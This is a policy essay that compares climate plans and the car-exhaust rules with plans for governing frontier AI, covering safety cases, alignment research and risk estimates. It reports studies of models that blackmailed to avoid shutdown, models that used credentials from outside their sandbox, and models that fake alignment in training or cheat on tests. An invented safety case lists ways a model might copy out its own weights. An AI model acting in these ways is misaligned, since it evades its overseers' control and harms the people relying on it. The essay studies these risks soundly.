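A clear example of ending a harmful activity is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in fridges, aerosol cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it within about a decade. They tightened the schedule in 1990 and 1992. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for almost all purposes by 1996, and poorer countries by 2010.

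*The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes this success partly to the availability of substitutes. Substitutes worked because people wanted cold fridges rather than CFCs themselves, and a different coolant keeps milk just as cold. Some were not ready in 1987, but the prospect of limits gave chemical companies a reason to finish developing them. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements.

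The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Governments allowed exemptions where no good substitute existed yet, notably for asthma inhalers. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut back on those too.

Several of these conditions could hold for frontier AI. It has few producers, and they depend on advanced chips that governments can restrict. It is much less clear what would replace a frontier model.

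### Could a narrower or less autonomous AI be the substitute?

Like the oil producer, an AI developer often sells the same ability that makes its model dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of a system that gets better at writing code and might therefore also write code to copy itself. Similarly, a bank that wants a model to find flaws in its software before criminals do needs the same skill that the criminals want.

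Every litre of diesel releases 2.65 kg of CO2 whoever burns it, whereas almost everything people do with AI models is harmless. A better comparison for an AI company may be a morphine manufacturer. Morphine relieves pain and kills people through the same effects on the body, so governments allow it but license the makers and control who can get it. This comparison works well for misuse but less well for loss of control, where a model could cause harm while an honest customer was using it for an ordinary task.

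Narrow systems are one possible substitute. A hospital can use a system that only reads scans, and such a system will not plan a cyberattack. Less autonomous AI is another possible substitute. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own.

Neither option would cover the whole market. A narrow system that designs proteins can still be dangerous, because some proteins are toxins. A customer can also turn a model that only answers questions into one that acts, by writing a short program that repeatedly asks the model what to do next, does it and reports the result. And many customers are paying for autonomy. A software company, for example, would rather have a bug fixed overnight than receive advice about it.

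CFCs had a limited number of uses, so engineers could find a replacement for each, but AI's uses are not limited in this way. Hatz reports a similar point from critics of the nuclear comparison, who say that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of technology while AI has uses across the whole economy.

A company plan could still include substitution. Article 22 allowed for changes to what a company sells, and an AI law could require a developer to explain, for each of its most capable models, why a narrower or less autonomous one would not meet most customers' needs. A hospital might then get a model that only reads scans by default, while a bank might have to show why it needed a broader or more autonomous one.

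### The case for stopping

Some people think no safeguards will be good enough. The best-known group is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in a 2025 book that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like present methods.

In November 2025, MIRI researchers proposed a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and governments would track AI chips to enforce it. People could keep using today's safer applications. The ban would last until developers could exceed the limit without risking catastrophe, so even MIRI's proposed halt includes a condition for restarting, unlike net zero.

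The phase-out model partly suits people who believe that the next big training run could kill everyone. It aims to end the dangerous activity, and its limit is a number that outsiders can check. But CFC makers and steelmakers can phase out their emissions gradually because each tonne avoided does some good. People who fear the next big training run would see little value in a plan to do 20% fewer runs by 2030. They want a ban, and a company plan could then cover only the winding down, such as who guards the existing model weights and what happens to the chips.

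Four US nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They wrote in their complaint that no other industry may treat the development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

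The suit relies on California's unfair competition law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build better AI systems). No court had ruled on these allegations when the report appeared. A company could answer the groups' complaint about unsafe products by arguing that its product is safe. If a judge accepted that answer, the case would depend on the quality of the company's evidence.

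### The case for continuing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk from building AI depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, so how people build AI matters as well as whether they do. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In a passage that *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes, Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to exactly zero but thinks the right choices can make it very small.

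OpenAI's leaders take a similar position. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI and also propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Both companies earn their money from frontier models, which is a reason to treat their optimism with some caution. But people no longer paid by the industry also argue for strict conditions instead of a stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, wrote after quitting that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

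Amodei is surely right that choices affect the risk. Someone at MIRI could agree but still doubt that every developer will choose well, and a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

Others object even to conditions on development. President Trump favours rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China, and Swenson reports that Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The competition argument is strongest against a halt in one country, because that country would give up the benefits of frontier AI while developers elsewhere carried on. A worldwide halt would avoid this problem but would be hard to agree on. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States offered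 to hand dangerous nuclear activities over to an international body. Hatz recounts that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance.

Delay also has a cost in lost benefits, which a power company that switches to wind hardly faces. Suppose a new model would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and a safety rule holds it back for 60 days. The delay costs:

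100,000 × 60/365 ≈ 16,000 lives

If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the delay saves more lives than it loses only if it cuts the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1.6 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million, the cut only has to exceed 0.016 points. People who disagree about whether to wait may therefore agree about the medical benefits but disagree about how bad the worst case is. The lives lost to the delay are a good reason to keep safety checks quick, but a much weaker reason to have none, because a serious accident caused by a model would probably delay the medicines too.

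### What would a plan for continuing safely contain?

If development continues, a developer's plan needs something in place of a falling target. The usual proposal is to put the burden of proof on the developer, which must show that each significant step, such as a larger training run or a public release, is safe enough before taking it.

Developers' own documents already set conditions for continuing the activity, with no end date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt deployment and development among the features that such policies share.

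The burden of proof affects whether an activity continues during a dispute. If officials think a steelmaker's plan is poor, the furnaces keep running until the dispute is over. But an AI model without an adequate safety argument stays unreleased, which gives its developer a strong reason to produce good evidence quickly.

It also fits badly with Article 22's best-efforts standard. Best efforts are reasonable to ask of a steelmaker, because one missed target makes little difference to the climate. But a developer that tries its best to make a model safe and fails should not release it.

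The effect of a rule for continuing safely then depends almost entirely on how much proof it requires. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea itself, but "sufficient" safeguards can mean very little if the developer decides what is sufficient. If a law instead required developers to prove that the yearly chance of catastrophe was below one in a million, nobody could do it, and the rule would work as a ban. The dispute between MIRI and Amodei could continue under such a law as a dispute about how much evidence is enough.

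### How a safety case works

The standard way to meet a burden of proof in dangerous industries is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines this as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on one, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988.

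In a simplified, invented example, a developer wants 200 of its staff to use a new model as a coding assistant for three months but worries that the model might copy its own weights to a computer outside the company.

1. The developer states the setting: this model, these 200 people, these tools, three months.
2. It states the claim, which is that the model will not get a full copy of its weights out of the building.
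3. It breaks the claim into smaller ones. The weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. The only outgoing connection carries at most 1 gigabyte an hour, so a full copy would take 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. Staff check the traffic every day and would stop the transfer long before it finished.
4. It gives evidence for each part. Engineers measure the real speed of the connection. They also disguise 50 transfers as ordinary traffic, and the staff who check the logs catch all 50.
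5. It looks for ways the argument could fail. The model might compress the weights to a tenth of their size, which would cut the time to about four days. It might find a second connection, alter the logs, or persuade an employee to carry out a disk.
6. Someone who did not write the case tries to break it and decides whether to accept it.
7. The developer lists the changes that would end the approval, such as a new model, a new tool or a faster connection.

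The reviewer should notice that catching 50 out of 50 transfers shows with 95% confidence only that the staff miss fewer than about 6% of transfers like those (by the rule of three). A clever model might also use a method the engineers did not think of.

The seventh step keeps the burden of proof in force. Suppose a month later an engineer speeds up the connection to 100 gigabytes an hour. A compressed copy would then take one hour to transfer, and a daily check would come far too late. The model hasn't changed, but the argument no longer works, so the developer has to stop and write a new one. A climate plan has no close equivalent, because later changes don't undo the emissions a company avoided last year.

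OpenAI is the first large test of whether a developer can work this way. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The paper's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards at three stages. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely while staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after public release. A safety case for any of these stages would have to show that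 its safeguards are strong enough.

### Are safety cases good enough for AI?

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody has studied. Developers have no figure for how often a model will deceive its users, whereas aircraft engineers know how often a hydraulic pump fails.

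Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass the test. Companies' claims are also too vague to prove or disprove.

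Cotra would rather have companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy whatever works, outside scientists could help set standards, and readers could see which evaluators were thorough.

The objection applies to some safety cases more than others. In the coding example, the developer does not need to know the model's goals, because the argument depends on the speed of a cable and the people watching it. A developer can make this kind of argument mainly while the model stays inside the company. After a public release, when millions of users have connected the model to their own files and tools, the developer has to rely much more on how the model behaves, which is where the science is weakest. A regulator could reasonably accept safety cases for internal use some years before it accepts them for release.

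A safety case can also be bad because the people writing it already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently finished a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people working on it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. A developer whose earlier models have caused no disasters could easily make the same assumption about the next one, which is a reason to pay someone to argue that the model is unsafe.

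Who decides whether an activity is safe enough to proceed also matters. A British oil platform may not operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. If a delay costs the company $5 million a day, as in the earlier example, its leaders will find it hard to judge their own safeguards strictly.

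## Can a law require plans for a problem nobody has solved?

A safety case has to describe safeguards that work, and nobody knows of any that would reliably keep a much more capable AI system under control. Climate plans were easier to write because a company covered by Article 22 could choose most of its measures from ones that other companies already used, at prices it could look up. Legislators have occasionally ordered an industry to solve a problem before it knew how. The best-known attempt, to cut pollution from American car exhausts in the 1970s, succeeded years late. An AI law would do better to specify what a developer must show before its next step than to set a deadline for solving alignment.

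### Putting a price on each cut

Suppose the steelmaker that emits 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year has three ways to cut its emissions. To compare them, its engineers take the yearly cost of each, subtract any savings, and divide by the tonnes avoided. Electric furnaces that melt scrap might cost $300 million a year to finance, save $60 million a year in running costs and avoid 4 million tonnes:

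($300 million − $60 million) ÷ 4 million tonnes = $60 per tonne

Ranking the measures from cheapest to most expensive gives an abatement cost curve (abatement is any measure that reduces emissions). The figures here are invented.

| Measure | Yearly cut (million tonnes) | Cost per tonne | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recover waste heat | 1 | −$20 | −$20 million |
| Melt scrap in electric furnaces | 4 | $60 | $240 million |
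| Make iron with hydrogen instead of coal | 4 | $150 | $600 million |

Recovering waste heat has a negative cost because the fuel it saves is worth more than the equipment. To halve its emissions, the company would recover heat and melt scrap, at a net cost of $220 million a year. All three measures would cut 9 million tonnes for $820 million a year and leave 1 million tonnes of emissions. With such a table, a supervisor can see that if the company promises to halve its emissions but has budgeted only $50 million a year, either the promise or the budget is wrong.

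The curve leaves out how measures affect one another and how long they take. A company that closes its coal-fired furnaces, for example, has less waste heat to recover. The cheapest measure is also not always the one to start with. If a hydrogen plant takes ten years to build, a company that needs it by 2037 has to begin now.

The IPCC estimated in 2022 that measures costing $100 or less per tonne could at least halve global greenhouse gas emissions from their 2019 level by 2030. More than half of that reduction could come from measures costing less than $20 per tonne. Emissions have hardly fallen since, so a lack of known measures was not the main obstacle.

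### How much of the technology exists?

The final emission cuts needed to reach net zero are less certain. The International Energy Agency (IEA) rates the readiness of energy technologies from 1 (an idea on paper), through prototypes and full-size demonstrations, to 11 (a mature product). In its 2021 roadmap to net zero, technologies not yet on the market supplied nearly half of the emission cuts needed in 2050, a share that fell to around 35% in the 2023 edition. Most of the cuts needed by 2030 came from technologies already on sale.

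Carbon capture shows how long a technology can take to spread. Engineers have separated CO2 from natural gas for decades, but the IEA estimates that in early 2025 the world's plants could capture only a little over 50 million tonnes a year, or about 0.1% of annual CO2 emissions. Canada's Boundary Dam coal plant began capturing CO2 in 2014 with equipment designed for about a million tonnes a year, but it took more than eight years to capture its first 5 million tonnes. Hydrogen steel has also had setbacks. In 2025 ArcelorMittal dropped plans to convert two German steelworks, although the government had offered it €1.3 billion.

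A climate plan that relies on an immature technology can be partly wrong and still be useful. If hydrogen stays too expensive, the steelmaker can still cut 5 million tonnes with the other two measures. Energy technologies rarely become less ready. An electric furnace that works in 2026 will still work in 2036, whereas an alignment method that works on today's models might fail on the next ones.

### What can alignment training do so far?

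In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test with a fictional scenario, for example by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained this behavior out of its Claude models.

Many of their experiments used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which took the unethical option in 22% of tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations very similar to those in the tests, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more examples. Most surprisingly, they achieved the same improvement with 1/28 of the data by using conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma.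 These conversations were quite unlike the tests, where the AI itself has to act.

Some alignment training therefore carries over to very different situations, but training on near-copies of the test carried over much less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Two developers could both report a blackmail rate near zero even though only one had fixed the underlying problem. A regulator who reads such a score needs to know whether the developer trained the model on anything similar to the test.

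Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov's results, because both found that success depends on details of the training that researchers cannot yet predict well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical alignment training at the end could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had learned from earlier.

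Developers can improve a model's behavior quickly when they can see what is wrong. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1% (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

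### Why do good results on today's models say little about stronger ones?

Hubinger (2025), who works at Anthropic, thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but is still very worried. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that researchers have so far faced the easy versions of the alignment problem. People could tell whether a model had misbehaved by reading a record of what it had done. Misaligned models were also bad at hiding their misalignment, and often wrote down their intentions in their reasoning.

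Hubinger worries most about the danger from training models on long tasks in the real world. Suppose a developer trains a model to run a business for a year and rewards it for profit. The training reinforces whatever makes money over that time, which can include gathering resources, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. A model that came to value those things for themselves would have a reason to behave well during training, because otherwise its developer would change it. Once it behaved perfectly, the training would have nothing left to correct. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25%, and in late 2025 still considered it the most serious of the threats.

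Hubinger's essay is a year old, and one of the conditions that made the problem easy is already weakening. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity. Hubinger also has some hope for this approach, because a more capable model is better at pretending to be aligned but not obviously better at keeping signs of the pretense out of its internal activity.

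AI may also speed up the search for a solution. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The AI researchers' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks could show whether a fix worked, and nobody has such a benchmark for a model that hides its aims from its testers.

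Kutasov and colleagues call aligning superintelligent models an unsolved problem, and they say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

### Partial remedies for misuse

A plan against misuse can look more like a climate plan, because developers know several measures that help. They can filter dangerous requests, check who their customers are, or leave dangerous material out of training. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The removal therefore undid about a sixth of the increase:

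(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%

Moonshot also published the model's weights, so a skilled attacker could try to train the missing knowledge back in. A developer that keeps its weights private can do more to prevent misuse. Amodei wrote in a reply to critics, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

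People other than the developer can reduce the harm after a model is released. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for, and software makers can repair flaws before attackers find them. The climate campaigner's essay *Notes from the other existential risk* says the climate movement long treated adaptation, such as preparing for floods, as a kind of surrender, and urges people in AI safety not to make the same mistake. A developer's plan could support adaptation by giving software makers early access to a model that is good at finding flaws.

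A developer could list these measures and put a price on each, but it could not draw a proper cost curve. It would know how much computing power a stricter filter uses and how many customers it annoys, but not how many attacks it prevents. It could still adopt the measures that are obviously cheap. For loss of control, developers can list things to try, including better training, monitoring and restricted access, but nobody knows whether all of them together would be enough to keep control of a model more capable than the people overseeing it.

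### Is political will the real obstacle?

The essay *Is AI safety the new climate change?* argues that the main problem in both fields is a lack of will to use available solutions, rather than a lack of knowledge. It quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control. Shlegeris used to think that resolving misalignment would take some very deep insight, but now thinks that about 40 measures, none especially hard, would probably remove most of the problem.

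Others have become more optimistic too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%. Optimists point out that models learn a good deal about human values from their training text, and that they improve gradually enough for developers to correct mistakes. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says in the same article that the field is still working "on easy mode".

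Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, gives the most detailed version of the political view. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sets out how much time different levels of political will would allow for safety work. With strong international cooperation, the world might have ten years, while a leading company acting alone might have two to nine months before its competitors caught up. Greenblatt estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7% with the most political will and 75% with the least.

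These numbers are personal judgements, but if they are roughly right, willingness to act matters a great deal. It also has limits, since even ten years of cooperation would leave a 7% chance of an AI takeover, far above any risk that regulators accept in aviation or nuclear power. Shlegeris estimates a 40% chance of takeover in the same essay that quotes the list of 40 measures.

A law requiring plans suits the view that the problem is political well. If companies know of 40 useful measures and have not taken them, the law can require them to take each one or explain why not. People who think the technical problem is unsolved should want those measures too. But the two sides would disagree about whether a developer that had completed the list should be allowed to carry on, because those who doubt the list would want more evidence first.

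### How did the US force carmakers to clean up exhausts?

In the 1960s carmakers said they could not quickly reduce the exhaust fumes polluting American cities, and legislators had some reason to doubt them. In 1964 the industry told California it could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. The state then approved four devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers found they could have their own controls ready for 1966.

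Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, new cars from model year 1975 had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 models. From 1976 they also had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models. Congress based these cuts on how clean the air needed to be to protect people's health, although no car on sale could achieve them. Companies could not sell a car without a certificate that it met the limits, and the maximum fine was $10,000 per car, more than twice the price of a typical new one. Lawyers call this kind of law technology-forcing because it requires more than existing technology can deliver, so that companies will develop something better.

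Engineers already had a promising device, the catalytic converter. In it, hot exhaust flows over a metal such as platinum, which helps carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form CO2 and water. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a version in the 1950s, and some factories used converters on forklift trucks. But lead in petrol ruined the metal, and a car's converter had to last for 50,000 miles. The government dealt with the lead by making larger filling stations sell unleaded petrol from July 1974.

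Nitrogen oxides were harder to control. A converter breaks them down by removing their oxygen, which works badly when the exhaust has plenty of spare oxygen. But the other two pollutants need oxygen to burn. In 1970 nobody had a practical way to remove all three from a car's exhaust.

The EPA refused the carmakers a delay in 1972. After a federal appeals court sent the decision back in 1973, the agency allowed one more year but set interim limits strict enough that most new American cars had converters in 1975. Congress and the EPA granted further delays. The original limit on unburnt fuel took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, five and six years late. By then engineers had combined a new converter with a sensor that kept the oxygen in the exhaust at the right level, so one device could deal with all three pollutants. But Congress had loosened the nitrogen oxide limit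 in 1977, and the original figure did not take effect until 1994.

The law worked best where engineers already had something to improve. Other companies also helped because they stood to gain. Corning developed a ceramic honeycomb to hold the metal, and Honda showed that its new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a converter, which made it harder for American carmakers to call the limits impossible. Everyone could check the result because the EPA ran cars on rollers in a laboratory and measured grams of pollution per mile.

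California tried the same approach with electric cars and had less success. In 1990 it required the largest carmakers to make 2% of their 1998 sales emission-free, and 10% of their 2003 sales. Batteries were still too heavy and expensive, and in 1996 the state dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. Electric cars became popular only later, with lithium-ion batteries that manufacturers had first developed for electronics.

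### Does AI meet the same conditions?

The table compares the conditions that helped reduce car exhaust pollution with the situation for AI. Its assessments of AI are inferences from the evidence on alignment and misuse.

| Condition | Car exhausts in 1970 | Misuse of AI | Loss of control of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A test shows whether the fix works | Yes, in grams per mile | Partly, by having specialists attack the safeguards | Not for a model that hides its aims |
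| Engineers have something to improve | Yes for two pollutants, hardly for the third | Yes, several partial measures | Some methods, with no known route to enough |
| Someone profits from a solution | Converter makers and rival carmakers | Security companies | Partly, since customers want reliable models |
| The government can block sales | Yes | Yes, if a law allows it | Only in part, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it |
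| A delay does limited harm | Yes, more smog for a few years | Depends on the model | Perhaps not, if the harm is permanent |

The lack of a good test is the most serious gap. Even with cars, a company could cheat once the test was predictable. In 2015 the EPA found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory test and run cleanly only then. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers caught this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A misaligned AI model might itself cheat on a test without its developer knowing, and no instrument comparable to an emissions meter exists to detect it.

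Whether a legal deadline helps also depends on how hard the problem is. Hubinger cites a chart by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, that compares possible levels of difficulty for alignment to building a steam engine at the easy end, then the Apollo programme, and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science, at the hard end. A deadline can help at the Apollo level, where money and effort bring a solution closer, but at the P versus NP level it would do little except encourage companies to claim success. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is very possible and does not rule out something harder, which is too uncertain to justify writing a completion date into law.

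A government's threat to withhold approval of a new AI model may be more believable than a threat to stop car production, unless the government fears that foreign developers would take the lead. The appeals court reasoned in 1973 that wrongly refusing to delay the limits could stop car production and eliminate many jobs, while wrongly delaying them would add only a little pollution. For AI the balance may be reversed. A developer that could not release a new model could still sell its older ones, so refusing permission would do much less damage than closing a car factory, and giving permission too early could do far more.

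### Are developers' safety frameworks overconfident?

If the problem is unsolved, a plan should state that. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers' frameworks fail to do this. They reviewed frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025. The paper is part of a MIRI series in which authors speak only for themselves.

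Collman and colleagues compare frontier AI to a walk through a minefield. A careful walker avoids the mines that a detector finds, tries to improve the detector, and allows for the mines it misses. They think developers' frameworks mostly deal with the dangers already found. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in its framework that very persuasive AI might be dangerous but that it did not yet understand the danger well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood danger is still part of the total risk. They would let a company leave it out if the company had good reason to think the risk was below some stated level, but not just because it was hard to study.

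They also object to how developers describe test results. A model may still have a dangerous ability that testers did not find, but Google DeepMind wrote of models that "pose" severe risks when it should have written of models it had assessed to pose them. None of the frameworks specified how often the tests might miss a dangerous ability or how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions.

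One reply from developers and their defenders is that the frameworks Collman and colleagues reviewed are old, and developers now publish much more. Anthropic produces regular risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026), who had doubted the value of these reports, welcomes them because they reveal a lot that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. But their details still support part of the criticism. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic issued an honest correction saying that some passages covered only failures similar to those it had already seen in that model, not unfamiliar ones.

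Commitments to stop, by contrast, have been getting weaker. Collman and colleagues noted that Anthropic had deleted a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In October 2026 Mowshowitz discussed a complaint from the campaigner Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it could not show that the risk was low enough. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that does not know what it will face needs flexibility, but the public then cannot rely on its plan to know when it would stop.

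Collman and colleagues accept the objection that any number for the total risk would be a guess. They still want developers to publish one, with its uncertainty and the reasoning behind it, so that other people can challenge it. They expect that honest numbers would show the risk to be unacceptable, which many people at the companies would dispute. Their request doesn't depend on that expectation, because a developer that thinks the risk is tiny should find its estimate easier to publish.

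In practice, an honest risk estimate could put a developer at a disadvantage. The first developer to write that its next model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would frighten investors and give evidence to people suing it, while a competitor that wrote "low" would not. A law could reduce this problem by requiring an estimate from every developer. Collman and colleagues would also accept closed sessions, provided the regulators and auditors present could spot inadequate safeguards and had the power to stop the work.

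### What could an honest plan contain?

Suppose a developer wants its next model to run research projects for weeks with little supervision, but admits that it cannot yet tell whether such a model would hide its aims. A plan to address this uncertainty might contain the following, with all figures invented.

- **A research milestone.** By June 2027, the developer's auditors should be able to detect hidden aims in test models. Outside researchers build 40 models and secretly train a hidden aim into 20 of them.
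- **The evidence needed for the next step.** The auditors must find the hidden aim in all 20 and wrongly accuse no more than two of the others. Until then, the new model may not work unsupervised.
- **The weaknesses of that evidence.** Even 20 out of 20 shows with 95% confidence only that the auditors miss fewer than about 14% of such cases. Aims that researchers plant may also be easier to find than aims that arise by themselves.
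- **What happens if the evidence does not arrive.** People keep reviewing the model's work, and the developer trains nothing more capable. After two failed attempts, it explains to the regulator what went wrong and changes its approach.
- **The cost of waiting.** If a delay costs $5 million a day, as in the earlier example, 180 days cost $900 million. The developer shows that it could afford this without breaking its contracts or running out of money.

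Parts of this resemble what researchers already propose. Hubinger recommends studying test models with deliberate flaws, because researchers then know the right answer. Under a plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the company would audit a model during training, return to an earlier version if it found signs of misalignment, and try again. If the attempts kept failing in the same way, the company would change plans and explain as well as it could why alignment did not seem achievable. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* also bases decisions about when to pause, and when to hand work over to AI, on how well the safety work has gone.

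The plan should also list the assumptions that all have to hold. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* makes this point about Google's plan of April 2025, which it considers the best of any frontier developer's. It lists eight conditions and argues that the whole plan fails if any one of them is false. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all eight were true would be:

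0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

The steelmaker's plan is more robust because each of its three measures cuts emissions even if the others fail. A developer can make its plan more robust too by adding a separate route to the same goal. If two independent routes each have a 43% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 68%. Independent routes may be hard to find, since a model that can fool its auditors may also be able to fool the people monitoring it.

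A law would have to treat the parts of such a plan differently. It can require a developer to put real effort into the research, and a supervisor can check how many people and how much computing power the developer assigned. It should not punish a developer just for missing a research milestone, because developers would then choose milestones they were sure to reach. The heavy penalty should be for taking the next step without the required evidence. The regulator, or outside specialists it trusts, should have to agree to the test in advance, so that a developer cannot make it easier as the deadline approaches.

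## Can a yearly plan keep up with AI?

A test that a regulator and a developer agree on in January may be too easy by December. By one common measure, AI systems now improve about tenfold in a year. A steelworks changes little in that time, so Article 22's yearly updates and five-year targets suited it. A plan for frontier AI could keep up only if new models and new abilities triggered updates, with scheduled updates as a fallback.

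### Why can a steelmaker afford to miss a year?

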